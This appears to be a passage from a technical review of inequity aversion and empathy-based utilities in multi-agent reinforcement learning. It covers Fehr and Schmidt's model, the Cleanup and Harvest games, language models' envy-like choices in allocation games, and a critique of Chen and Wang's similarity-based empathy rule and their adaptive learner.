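Envy explains why someone would pay for this. Punishing a free rider costs the punisher something but also reduces the free rider's lead. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the threat of punishment from a single person can make everyone else contribute, even if the others are selfish. That person must feel enough guilt to contribute when the others do, and enough envy to punish when someone doesn't. In a group of n, the second condition is

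c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α)),

where c is the cost of taking one point from somebody else. With four players and α = 4, punishment is credible if c is below about 0.27. So envy makes cooperation harder when agents can only cooperate or defect, and easier when they can also punish cheaply. The model still has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, however, and says nothing about whether agents would learn to reach the better one.

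### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the model from payoff tables to simulated worlds where agents learn by trial and error. Their two five-agent games, Cleanup and Harvest, are earlier versions of the worlds that Willis and colleagues used. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 squares around itself. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. It can also fine another agent with a beam, in which case the user loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

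In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water that feeds their field, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody earns anything until some agent leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no direct reward, and the new apples go to whoever is in the field.

In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back at a given spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

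| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

A group that strips the field early has nothing to eat for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, but each agent still gains by taking the next apple before another does.

In such worlds, agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment. If they compared only their latest rewards, an agent that had just eaten would look rich beside one that had eaten a step earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a running total e that fades over time. At each step,

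e ← d × e + r,

where r is the new reward and d is a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns from its own r, minus α times the average amount by which the others' totals exceed its own, and minus β times the average amount by which its own total exceeds theirs. All agents can see all the totals, which would be impossible if rewards were hidden.

Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values aren't comparable with those for a one-shot game, because the penalty applies again at every step until the gap fades. If d is 0.9, for example, one apple adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the gap, summed over time. An agent that is already ahead of everyone then loses 0.5 points through guilt for eating it, half of what the apple is worth. An envious agent loses 12.5 points when one richer neighbour eats an apple.

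Hughes and colleagues first checked that agents learned to act on these preferences in small two-player games. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples, and envious agents pressed one that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples. Neither action earned the agent anything, and selfish agents pressed neither button.

### Which aversion helped in which game

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
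|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement in a group of five guilty agents | Small improvement in a group of five guilty agents |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents ended up with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, since this creates apples for the others. Envy doesn't encourage cleaning as directly. An envious agent can fine free riders, but they don't learn from the fine that they should have been cleaning.

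Harvest requires agents to hold back, and guilt was a noisy signal of when to do so, because whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly. A fine, in contrast, reaches an agent when and where it is taking too much. One envious agent was enough to keep the group's harvest sustainable, much like the single punisher in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

This success may depend on how little an agent lost by fining another. It gave up 1 point to remove 50 from the other, so c is 0.02, and under Fehr and Schmidt's condition any α above about 0.09 would make punishment credible in a group of five. Each fine also removed 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe the total loss as huge. A group can therefore preserve its apples and still lose much of their value to fines.

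Both effects seem to depend largely on timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The harm from overpicking or neglecting the water appears much later, when an agent can hardly connect it with what it did. A penalty for inequality arrives at once and so works as an early warning, but only where selfish behaviour quickly produces unequal rewards.

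Hughes and colleagues concluded that guilty agents are quite exploitable, since cooperation in Cleanup needed a group made up largely or entirely of them. This is consistent with the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where a guilty agent stops cooperating with a defector, because in a group an agent can be ahead of one member and behind another. Guilt towards the poorer member can keep the agent cleaning, and the richer member also eats the apples that grow as a result.

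### Later tests of inequity aversion

Two later comparisons give a less favourable picture. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained guilty agents with the same β of 0.05, using an open-source version of the games. The groups collected less than selfish agents did in both games:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 484 | 622 |
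| Guilty | 432 | 495 |
| Guilty, weighted by impact | 663 | 686 |

The last row is their own method. Each agent estimates how much every other agent has changed its surroundings, as a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies that agent's reward by this number before comparing it with its own. An agent that earned a lot but contributed little counts as poor, so others respond to it with guilt. This raised the total but did not spread the work. In the Cleanup episodes they inspected, one agent cleaned while the rest stayed in the field.

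The Cleanup result challenges Hughes and colleagues more than the Harvest result does, because guilt was supposed to help in Cleanup, whereas they had also found it weak in Harvest. The learning procedure may explain why the two studies disagree. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used another algorithm, PPO, for Cleanup, and when they tried it in Harvest, all the methods scored about the same. They also did not tune the settings for each method.

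### Altruism and fairness in one utility

The second comparison comes from Wei and colleagues. They wrote *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* for a 2022 conference and posted it in July 2026, so its baselines are those of several years ago. Their utility combines a fixed share weight with a preference for equality. With w for the weight on the partner's reward,

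U = ((1 − w) × own^ρ + w × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum from the previous section. As ρ falls, the agent values unequal rewards less, and in the limit only the smaller of the two rewards counts. The table shows how an agent with w = 0.7 values three ways of dividing 10 points.

| Own reward, partner's reward | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
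| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.7 |

With the plain sum, this agent would rather give everything away than share equally. At ρ = 0.2, it prefers the equal split by a wide margin. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's agent, it never becomes envious, because its effective λ, w/(1 − w) × (own/partner's)^(1 − ρ), shrinks as the partner gets richer but stays positive. With these settings, λ is about 4.1 towards a partner with half as much and 1.3 towards one with twice as much. The lack of envy may explain why Wei and colleagues' agents tended not to punish free riders.

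Wei and colleagues also applied the formula to the rewards that followed each action, giving later rewards less weight, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of past rewards.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times. The equality score ranges from 0, when one agent has or does everything, to 1, when both have or do the same amount.

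| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Pair's reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness (w = 0.7, ρ = 0.2) | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Both learn from the average reward | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

Pairs that learned from the average reward cleaned nearly as much as the best pairs, but one agent did all the cleaning and ate almost nothing, like the full-time cleaner described earlier. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs under the combined utility and in three under inequity aversion.

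Further runs in Cleanup separated the effects of altruism (w) and fairness (ρ). A higher w increased the total amount of cleaning, although rewards and work became very unequal when w was extreme. A lower ρ made both rewards and cleaning more equal but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, the pair earned 0.72 points per step with the combined utility, 0.58 with the average reward, 0.49 when selfish and 0.43 with inequity aversion. These figures come from training every method with the same random seed, so they are weak evidence for the ranking. Selfish agents stripped the field at the same rate, which gave them an equality score of 0.99 and left a preference for equality with nothing to correct. Even in groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and a value of −10 helped only partly.

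Inequity aversion thus did worse than selfishness in three of the four later comparisons and only slightly better in the fourth. Both papers used it as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to optimize its performance, and neither paper's results test a lone envious agent that fines the others. The results do suggest that the benefit of guilt depends on the algorithm and group size.

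### Envy-like choices in language models

Researchers have also looked for these preferences in language models, which nobody trained with an explicit α or β. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models, among them GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, to choose one of four allocations between themselves and another model. In one version, the options were:

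| Option | Own points | Other model's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

After the model made its first choice, the researchers told it that it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and let it change its answer. They then showed it a choice they had assigned to the other model and let it change its answer again. Combining 56 pairings, four score messages and four assigned choices gave 896 conversations for each set of options.

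Under Fehr and Schmidt's utility, option A is worth 5 − 2α and option B is worth 4 − 2β. A model that picks B gives up a point to be ahead, which makes sense if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. Options C and D offer the same lead as B for fewer points, so no values of α and β make them better than B. A constant λ would have to be below −1 to do so.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, and Mistral Small 3.2 chose it reliably. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral as consistently cooperative because it justified B by fairness, but they suspect that the other two models' ethical language hides a competitive motive. If the choice is the same, these labels rest on what the models wrote about it. Llama 4 Maverick had the most envious profile and moved to options that hurt the other model even when they also hurt Llama. In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C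 after an aggressive move by its opponent. It gave up four points to gain a lead, though it could have gained the same lead by choosing B and giving up only one point.

Some of these choices may be mistakes. DeepSeek's justification for an option that gave it −3 and the other model −4 was partly that the other model would end up one point ahead, when it would end up one point behind. The instructions also presented the task as an evaluation scored out of 100 and included who was leading, which may have led a model to treat winning as the task.

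The Ultimatum Game is a cleaner test of α, and it gives the opposite result. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), three of four model families, all but DeepSeek's, accepted lower offers than people did (p < 0.01 for each), which implies less envy than in humans.

Language models can nevertheless punish unequal splits between others more often than people do. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people and language models that could pay to punish an unequal split between two other parties. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for humans, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment rose sharply between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed about level up to 20:10. This pattern looks more like a rule against any unequal split. A penalty proportional to the gap, as in Fehr and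 Schmidt's formula, would not produce it.

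## An empathy weight that follows the similarity of rewards

Chen and Wang made an agent's weight on its partner's reward depend on how far apart the two agents' recent rewards are, regardless of who is ahead. The weight is positive when those rewards are similar and negative when they are very different. Under inequity aversion, by contrast, the weight changes sign when one agent overtakes the other.

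### Shared and opposed fortunes

The idea comes from a hypothesis about early human life. People hunting alone seldom succeed, so self-interest leads them to hunt in groups, whose members eat or go hungry together. Chen and Wang suppose that repeatedly sharing these outcomes produces empathy, which leads members to help each other and strengthens the group. They see a similar process in birds and monkeys, where one animal's alarm warns all the others, so each can spend less time on watch while the group notices danger sooner.

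On this account, counter-empathy arises as the group grows. Members differ in ability, some get more than others, and they begin to compete. One member's gain then tends to coincide with another's loss, and members come to resent what their rivals receive.

*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) describes a related idea from research on human cooperation. One individual's stake s in another is how much of the other's gain or loss eventually comes back to the first. Giving up C to provide the other with a benefit B is worthwhile if sB > C. The stake can also be negative, and it can change with the situation. Two footballers who play for the same club but different countries gain from each other's success in club matches and lose from it when their countries play each other.

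A stake describes the situation, whereas λ describes what an agent wants. An agent that knows its stake can act on it without empathy. Chen and Wang's hypothesis implies that λ should come to resemble the stake, becoming positive where agents depend on each other's success and negative where they compete.

### The analogy with Hebb's rule

Chen and Wang based the form of their model on Hebb's rule from neuroscience. As they state it, the connection between two neurons strengthens if they are active at the same time and weakens if they are active at different times. In their analogy, agents are the neurons, receiving a reward is being active, and empathy is the connection. They conclude that empathy should increase when two agents' payoffs are "correlated and similar" and decrease otherwise.

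They write that the synaptic rule was an inspiration and illustrates that similar dynamics are possible at different levels of organisation. They do not claim that synapses cause empathy to work this way. A flaw in the analogy therefore doesn't refute the model, but the differences between the two rules help to explain where the model gives odd results.

One difference is that Hebb's original 1949 statement requires causation. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* quotes his condition that one cell "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" the other. The later slogan, "neurons that fire together wire together", mentions only firing at the same time, and Chen and Wang's version is closer to the slogan.

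Hebb's rule is also gradual. *General differential Hebbian learning* gives the standard equation, in which the product of the two neurons' activities sets the rate at which their connection changes, so the connection builds up over time. Chen and Wang's formula calculates λ afresh from recent rewards rather than adjusting its previous value.

Finally, when two neurons are silent, the product of their activity is zero, so their connection doesn't change. *Phasic Dopamine Changes and Hebbian Mechanisms during Probabilistic Reversal Learning* describes a simulation with an extra term that prevents two barely active neurons from strengthening their connection. Chen and Wang's formula has no such term, and two agents that receive no reward get the highest possible λ.

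### The formula

The agents first scale their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so λ depends on how they do the scaling. They must also be able to see each other's rewards, which Chen and Wang state as an assumption. Each agent then compares its own rewards over the last n rounds, including the current one, with those of its partner:

λ = 1 − (2/√n) × √(sum of the squared gaps).

This is the same as 1 minus twice the root-mean-square gap. If both agents receive the same rewards in every round, so that the gap between them is constant, the formula reduces to

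λ = 1 − 2 × gap.

In such a settled state, λ is 1 when rewards are equal, 0 when they differ by 0.5, and −1 when one agent gets the maximum and the other gets nothing.

Because the formula squares the gaps, one large gap lowers λ more than several small gaps with the same total. Over four rounds, a gap of 0.25 in every round gives λ = 0.5, while a gap of 1 in one round and equal rewards in the other three give λ = 0.

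The length of the window determines how much a betrayal matters. The values in this table are calculated from the formula and assume that rewards were equal until the partner received 1 and the agent received 0.

| Rounds in the window | λ after one betrayal | λ after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Chen and Wang used a window of two rounds in all their experiments. With this window, one betrayal takes λ from 1 to about −0.41, and a second takes it to −1. Any two rounds of equal rewards bring it back to 1, which is full empathy. The tested agents' empathy therefore does not depend on the long shared history in Chen and Wang's hypothesis.

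Under the similarity rule, the past changes how much an agent cares about its partner. The past can also affect the choices of an agent with a fixed weight, but only by changing what the agent expects. When Albarracin and colleagues' agents had a fixed share weight of 0.35 and learned about their partners, they cooperated 67 percent of the time after two cooperative moves of their own and 47 percent after two defections.

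Each agent maximises what Chen and Wang call its empathetic utility, which is the sum of all agents' rewards, each multiplied by the agent's current λ towards the agent that receives it. An agent has no gap with itself, so its weight on its own reward is always 1. With two agents, the sum is the familiar own reward + λ × partner's reward, except that λ now changes. In a larger group, Chen and Wang don't average the others' rewards, so if five agents all earn the same, an agent's own reward makes up only a fifth of its utility.

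### Rich and poor partners

The window includes the current round, so a change in the partner's reward also changes the weight on it. In a settled state where the agent always receives x and its partner always receives y, the empathetic utility is

E = x + y − 2y × |x − y|.

This is the two agents' total reward minus an inequality penalty that grows with the partner's reward. The table shows the result for three agents.

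| Partner's reward | Utility if own reward is 0 | Utility if own reward is 0.5 | Utility if own reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

An agent with nothing gains slightly when its partner has a small income. The gain peaks at 0.125 when the partner receives 0.25. It falls to zero at 0.5, and above that the agent loses more as its partner earns more. This is a plausible model of envy.

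The last column is harder to defend. An agent that receives the maximum has a utility of 1 if its partner gets nothing and 0.875 if its partner gets 0.25, so it would refuse to give a small income to a partner who has nothing, even if its own reward stayed the same. This happens because the similarity rule treats any large gap as a sign of rivalry, even when the agent is ahead. Guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's model has the opposite effect, since an agent that is ahead wants a poorer partner to catch up.

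An agent can also gain utility by discarding some of its own reward. If its partner receives 0.75, an agent with a reward of 1 has a utility of 1.375, but an agent with a reward of 0.75 has a utility of 1.5. Whenever the partner earns more than 0.5, extending the agent's lead increases the penalty by more than it increases the agent's own reward. Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1 to rule out this kind of waste.

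### The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Chen and Wang used the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Dividing these by 5 scales them to between 0 and 1. The weights and utilities below are again calculated from the formula, not measured in their experiments. They apply to a settled state, where both agents repeat the same moves.

| Outcome for the agent | Own reward | Partner's reward | λ | Empathetic utility |
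|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| It exploits its partner | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Its partner exploits it | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Against a cooperator, the agent now does better by cooperating (1.2) than by defecting (1). Against a defector, it does better by defecting (0.4) than by cooperating (−1). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the game has become a stag hunt.

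If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 1.2p − (1 − p) on average, and defecting is worth p + 0.4(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good only if

1.6p ≥ 1.4, or p ≥ 0.875.

The agent therefore needs to be at least 87.5 percent confident that its partner will cooperate before it should cooperate too. If the partner chooses at random, cooperating is worth 0.1 and defecting 0.7, so two ordinary learners that start by choosing at random would probably learn to defect, even with this utility. If Chen and Wang's agents cooperate, how they select actions must be part of the reason.

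A constant λ of 1 would give the same utilities as the similarity rule in three of the four cases. One of these is exploiting a partner, where the partner receives 0 and the weight on its reward makes no difference. In the fourth, an exploited agent would have a utility of 1 with the constant λ and would go on cooperating, but it has a utility of −1 under the similarity rule. In this game, counter-empathy only makes the victim stop cooperating and does nothing to deter the exploiter.

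The four utilities are also exactly 0.4 times those of an inequity-averse agent whose envy weight α and guilt weight β are both 0.5, so in a settled state of this game the two agents have the same preferences. Chen and Wang contrast their method with earlier ones that included the difference between payoffs in the objective. Their method does produce different preferences in other games, as the rich agent's attitude to a poor partner shows.

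With the two-round window, the game also depends on what happened in the previous round:

| Outcome for the agent | After equal rewards | After a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| It exploits its partner | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Its partner exploits it | −0.41 | −1 |

After a round with equal rewards, an agent must be about 80 percent confident that its partner will cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice. After a betrayal, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again for one round, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. This is true for both agents, because the formula doesn't depend on which of them betrayed the other. If both then defect, their rewards are equal and the game becomes a stag hunt again, but each has just seen the other defect. Agents that looked only at the current round could easily keep defecting after a single mistake.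 The fixed-weight pairs of Albarracin and colleagues quickly resumed cooperating after such a mistake, but they were easy to exploit.

### Equal rewards are not shared fortunes

Chen and Wang write that payoffs should be both correlated and similar, but their formula measures only similarity. Payoffs can have either property without the other, as these invented examples for a two-round window show.

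| First agent's rewards | Second agent's rewards | Correlation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | undefined | 1 |

In the first row, the agents' rewards rise and fall together, but one agent always gets more, so λ is negative. In the second row, one agent gains exactly when the other loses, and λ is close to its maximum. The agents in the third row could be taking turns at a single meal. They end up with equal totals, but the formula treats them as complete enemies. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated worlds by comparing running totals instead of single rewards.

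Theories of interdependence usually concern changes in people's outcomes or how well their interests align, rather than how well off each person is. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* defines a person's stake in another by how changes in one person's fitness relate to changes in the other's. *Fostering Attachment Security* uses "correspondence of interests" to mean the degree to which an outcome that suits one partner also suits the other. Neither definition requires the two people to be equally well off.

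A learning rule from neuroscience would fit this better. *General differential Hebbian learning* describes a variant of Hebb's rule, originating with Kosko, that strengthens a connection when two activities change in the same direction and weakens it when they change in opposite directions. Applied to rewards, it would correctly distinguish the first two rows of the table. However, it would need a longer memory, because two observations can show only a perfect correlation or none. It would also give no result once rewards stopped changing, whereas the similarity rule always gives one.

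The experiment with the Eagles and the Rattlers supports Chen and Wang's hypothesis better than it supports their formula. The two teams' scores were equally close in every version, but people's reactions to the other team depended on whether the teams were competing or cooperating. The comparison is inexact because these scores were not yet rewards.

### Two starving agents

If two agents both receive nothing, the gap between their rewards is 0 and λ is 1, so they count as fully empathic, just like two agents that have plenty. The weight doesn't affect their utility while neither finds food, because it multiplies a reward of 0. But if they compete for the same scarce food, each has a negative stake in the other's success, and a λ of 1 is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

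Stewart and colleagues explain that scarcity can make stakes negative, especially where neighbours compete for the same resources. They cite an experiment in which pastoralists could destroy a partner's earnings without gaining anything themselves. Those who lived with persistent scarcity were twice as likely to do so as those from areas with higher yields.

Shared misfortune does sometimes bring people together. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of Chilean and Italian adults after earthquakes, in which those who were more strongly affected reported a greater sense of shared fate and more helping. The researchers also surveyed 1,006 people from several countries up to 14 times between March and August 2020. The participants' sense of shared fate tended to grow over these months,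 but their stated willingness to cooperate fell. It was also lower when infections were more common nearby. People with a strong sense of shared fate remained more willing to cooperate than others.

The difference seems to depend on whether people can do something for each other. After an earthquake, neighbours can help each other dig, whereas in a pandemic they may infect each other. Neighbours may be equally badly off in either case, so a formula that compares only their rewards would assign the same empathy weight to both cases.

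### Who caused the gap

The formula also does not include who is responsible for the rewards. Suppose two agents tend separate fields and hail destroys one crop. The unlucky agent gets 0, its neighbour gets 1, and λ falls just as it does after a betrayal. Conversely, two agents that defect against each other in every round have equal rewards, so λ is 1, the same as for two agents that always cooperate.

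People make the first of these mistakes too. Stewart and colleagues say that people may wrongly see a causal link between their own loss and someone else's gain, or wrongly believe that another's gain is bad for them. They argue that such errors lead to conflicts that better information could resolve. The similarity rule may therefore be a realistic model of human envy in this respect. But copying the mistake is a drawback for a designer who wants agents to cooperate, and better information about causes would not help an agent whose formula cannot use it.

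Other designs base the weight on something besides equal rewards. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent infers its social relationship with each partner and uses it to decide how much of its reward to give away. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) weights another agent's reward by how similar the two agents' artificial genes are.

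### Envy without much gloating

Chen and Wang write that counter-empathy in their model represents envy and gloating "to some extent". Envy is clear, because an agent with no reward has a utility of −1 when its partner gets the maximum. Gloating is less clear. Scaled rewards are never below 0, so a negative λ can only lower an agent's utility or leave it unchanged. If a rival loses everything, the agent escapes this penalty but gains nothing beyond its own reward.

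With a constant negative λ, this distinction would not affect behaviour, because the agent would still prefer its rival to have as little as possible. When λ depends on the gap between rewards, that preference may not hold. An agent with nothing has higher utility if a rich rival falls to 0.25 than if the rival falls to 0, because the weight is already positive at 0.25. A rich agent comes closest to gloating, since it prefers a partner with nothing to one with 0.25, but its utility still doesn't exceed its own reward of 1.

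### Chen and Wang's reply

Chen and Wang acknowledge that their rule "only gives a metric for the co-occurrence of similar rewards", but argue that it shows further capabilities in different situations. They say that using it doesn't mean cooperating blindly, because behaviour also depends on the environment and the type of opponent.

The calculations for the Prisoner's Dilemma support this for exploitation. The same formula supports cooperation with a cooperator and withdraws concern from a defector, without any separate instruction. It also works as intended where interdependent agents share what they get equally, as in the hunting groups that inspired it. But the reply is about what the agent does and doesn't address what λ measures, which is the problem in the cases of starvation, steady inequality and bad luck. In those cases, the agent responds to the environment in the wrong direction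 or cannot tell one environment from another.

A follow-up from the same institute, *Artificial empathy* (2020), derives empathy by optimising a free energy, a quantity from physics that includes a temperature. Changing the temperature moves the agents between modes called collectivity, equality, oligopoly and monopoly. In tests on four games, the equality mode increased cooperation, altruism and fairness, and agents became gradually more self-interested as they moved to the other modes. The model is more general than the 2019 rule, but a designer can now choose the mode to suit the task. Under the 2019 rule, agents had to work out from their rewards alone whether they were partners or rivals.

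## How the adaptive learner chooses actions, and its results in two matrix games

The similarity rule turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, but cooperating is then worthwhile only for an agent that is at least 87.5 percent sure its partner will cooperate. Ordinary learners seldom become that sure. Chen and Wang's Adaptive Empathetic Learner (AEL) can start cooperating without such confidence because it is optimistic at first, judging each action by the best result that action has produced. Later it judges actions by their average results.

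### From random to greedy play

AEL is a bandit algorithm, which means that it keeps an estimate for each action and neither models its partner nor plans ahead. Chen and Wang assume that the same combination of actions always brings the same rewards. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It acts at random for a set number of rounds.
2. It notes the lowest and highest rewards so far and scales rewards so that these become 0 and 1.
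3. For each action, it records the highest empathetic utility that the action has brought.
4. It enters a greedy phase, in which it always takes the action with the highest evaluation. The evaluation includes a bonus for a good record, which shrinks as the agent uses the action.
5. Now and then it resets its count of how often it has used each action, which restores the bonus.
6. Once the greedy phase has lasted a minimum number of rounds, the agent checks whether its recent rewards are changing. If they are, it goes back to random play.

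Because of the scaling, the units of reward don't matter. If a designer multiplies one agent's payoffs by ten, its best reward is still scaled to 1. The drawback is that two agents that each get their maximum reward count as equally well off, even if one receives ten times as much as the other.

The evaluation of an action a in the greedy phase is

A(a) = average(a) + (β^m × best(a) − average(a)) / √(k + 1).

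Here average(a) is a running average that gives the newest result a weight of 10 percent, best(a) is the record from step 3, and k is the number of times the agent has used the action since the last reset. The exponent m goes up by one when the agent has just had the highest utility on record and then falls short of it with this action. With β = 0.99, each such shortfall lowers the record by 1 percent.

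Right after a reset, k is 0 and the agent judges the action entirely by its record. After three uses, the evaluation is halfway between the record and the average, and after 99 uses a tenth of the bonus is left. In the pseudocode, the chance of a reset starts at 1 and appears to fall by 1/n in each greedy round, where n is the length of the run. If so, the agent resets its counts almost every round at first and hardly ever towards the end.

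### Why optimism favours cooperation

Suppose two AEL agents have played the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 at random. The formula for λ with a two-round window gives these utilities:

| Action | Average utility in random play | Best utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Defect | 0.63 | 1 |

An agent defects if it chooses actions by their average rewards, but cooperates if it chooses by the highest reward each action has produced, because its highest reward came from mutual cooperation. If both agents reset their counts at about the same time, both cooperate and each receives that reward, 1.2. The average reward for cooperating then rises towards 1.2, so cooperation no longer depends on the bonus.

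Neither optimism nor empathy would be enough alone to produce cooperation. A selfish optimist defects because the best payoff it remembers is the 5 points it got by exploiting its partner. An empathic agent that chooses actions by their average payoff also defects, as the table shows. Chen and Wang did not test either agent, although doing so would have shown how much each part of their design contributes.

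Optimistic learning was already well known among researchers who train agents with a common reward. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) describes distributed Q-learning, in which an agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result and ignores bad ones. This finds the best joint behaviour when results are certain, but can fail when they are partly random, because the agent never lowers an estimate that was raised by luck. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains hysteretic Q-learning, in which the agent also learns from bad results, but more slowly than from good ones. AEL is closest to the lenient learners in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which start out optimistic and gradually shift to judging actions by their average reward. Chen and Wang assume that rewards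 are certain, which rules out the case in which optimism is most likely to mislead an agent.

Without optimism, learners in a stag hunt tend towards the worse outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game like this, that is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner that chooses at random, so in the transformed Prisoner's Dilemma it is mutual defection. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that optimistic updates steered agents away from inferior equilibria in a grid world. But in a task where agents balance a ball together, optimistic agents scored only slightly higher than ordinary decentralised Q-learning (168.1 to 169.2 against 167.1).

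Optimistic agents can also lose more when a partner is unreliable. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compared agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a stag hunt on a 9 by 9 grid. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse hunted hares and earned about 20. When the researchers then added noise to the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

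AEL has some protection against this because its record for cooperating fades with each disappointment. After 18 disappointments, the record has shrunk from 1.2 to 1.001, still just above the record for defecting. After the 19th, it is 0.991, and an agent that has just reset its counts will try defecting first if the record for defecting hasn't faded too.

### What the regret claim assumes

Chen and Wang measure learning by regret, the difference between what an agent might have received and what it did receive. Over n rounds, their version is

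R = n × E* − total utility received,

where E* is the highest utility the agent got in any single round. They want R to be sublinear, which means that R/n approaches zero as the run gets longer. If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma at random for 250 rounds and cooperate in every round after that, each loses about 0.87 per random round compared with its best round. R then stays at about 217. This is 0.04 per round in a run of 5,000 rounds and 0.004 in a run of 50,000.

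They say that sublinear regret is easy to prove if β = 1 and the action that brings each agent its maximum utility is "consistent and unique", but they only sketch the argument. Agents whose random and greedy phases have different lengths will eventually be greedy at the same time. Each then chooses the action with the best record, and the result confirms the choice.

The claim is narrower than the experiments. It assumes that the records don't fade, but they faded in every run because β was 0.99. It also requires every agent to be an AEL agent, which excludes the runs with other partners. The Ultimatum Game doesn't meet the uniqueness condition, because a proposer gets its maximum utility from two different proposals. Random play must also become rare. If the agents played at random half the time indefinitely, regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma would grow by about 0.43 per round.

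Researchers more often use external regret, which measures how much more the best fixed action would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. It is a poor guide when partners react to what a player does. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players who minimise external regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting would always have earned more if the partner's moves had stayed the same.

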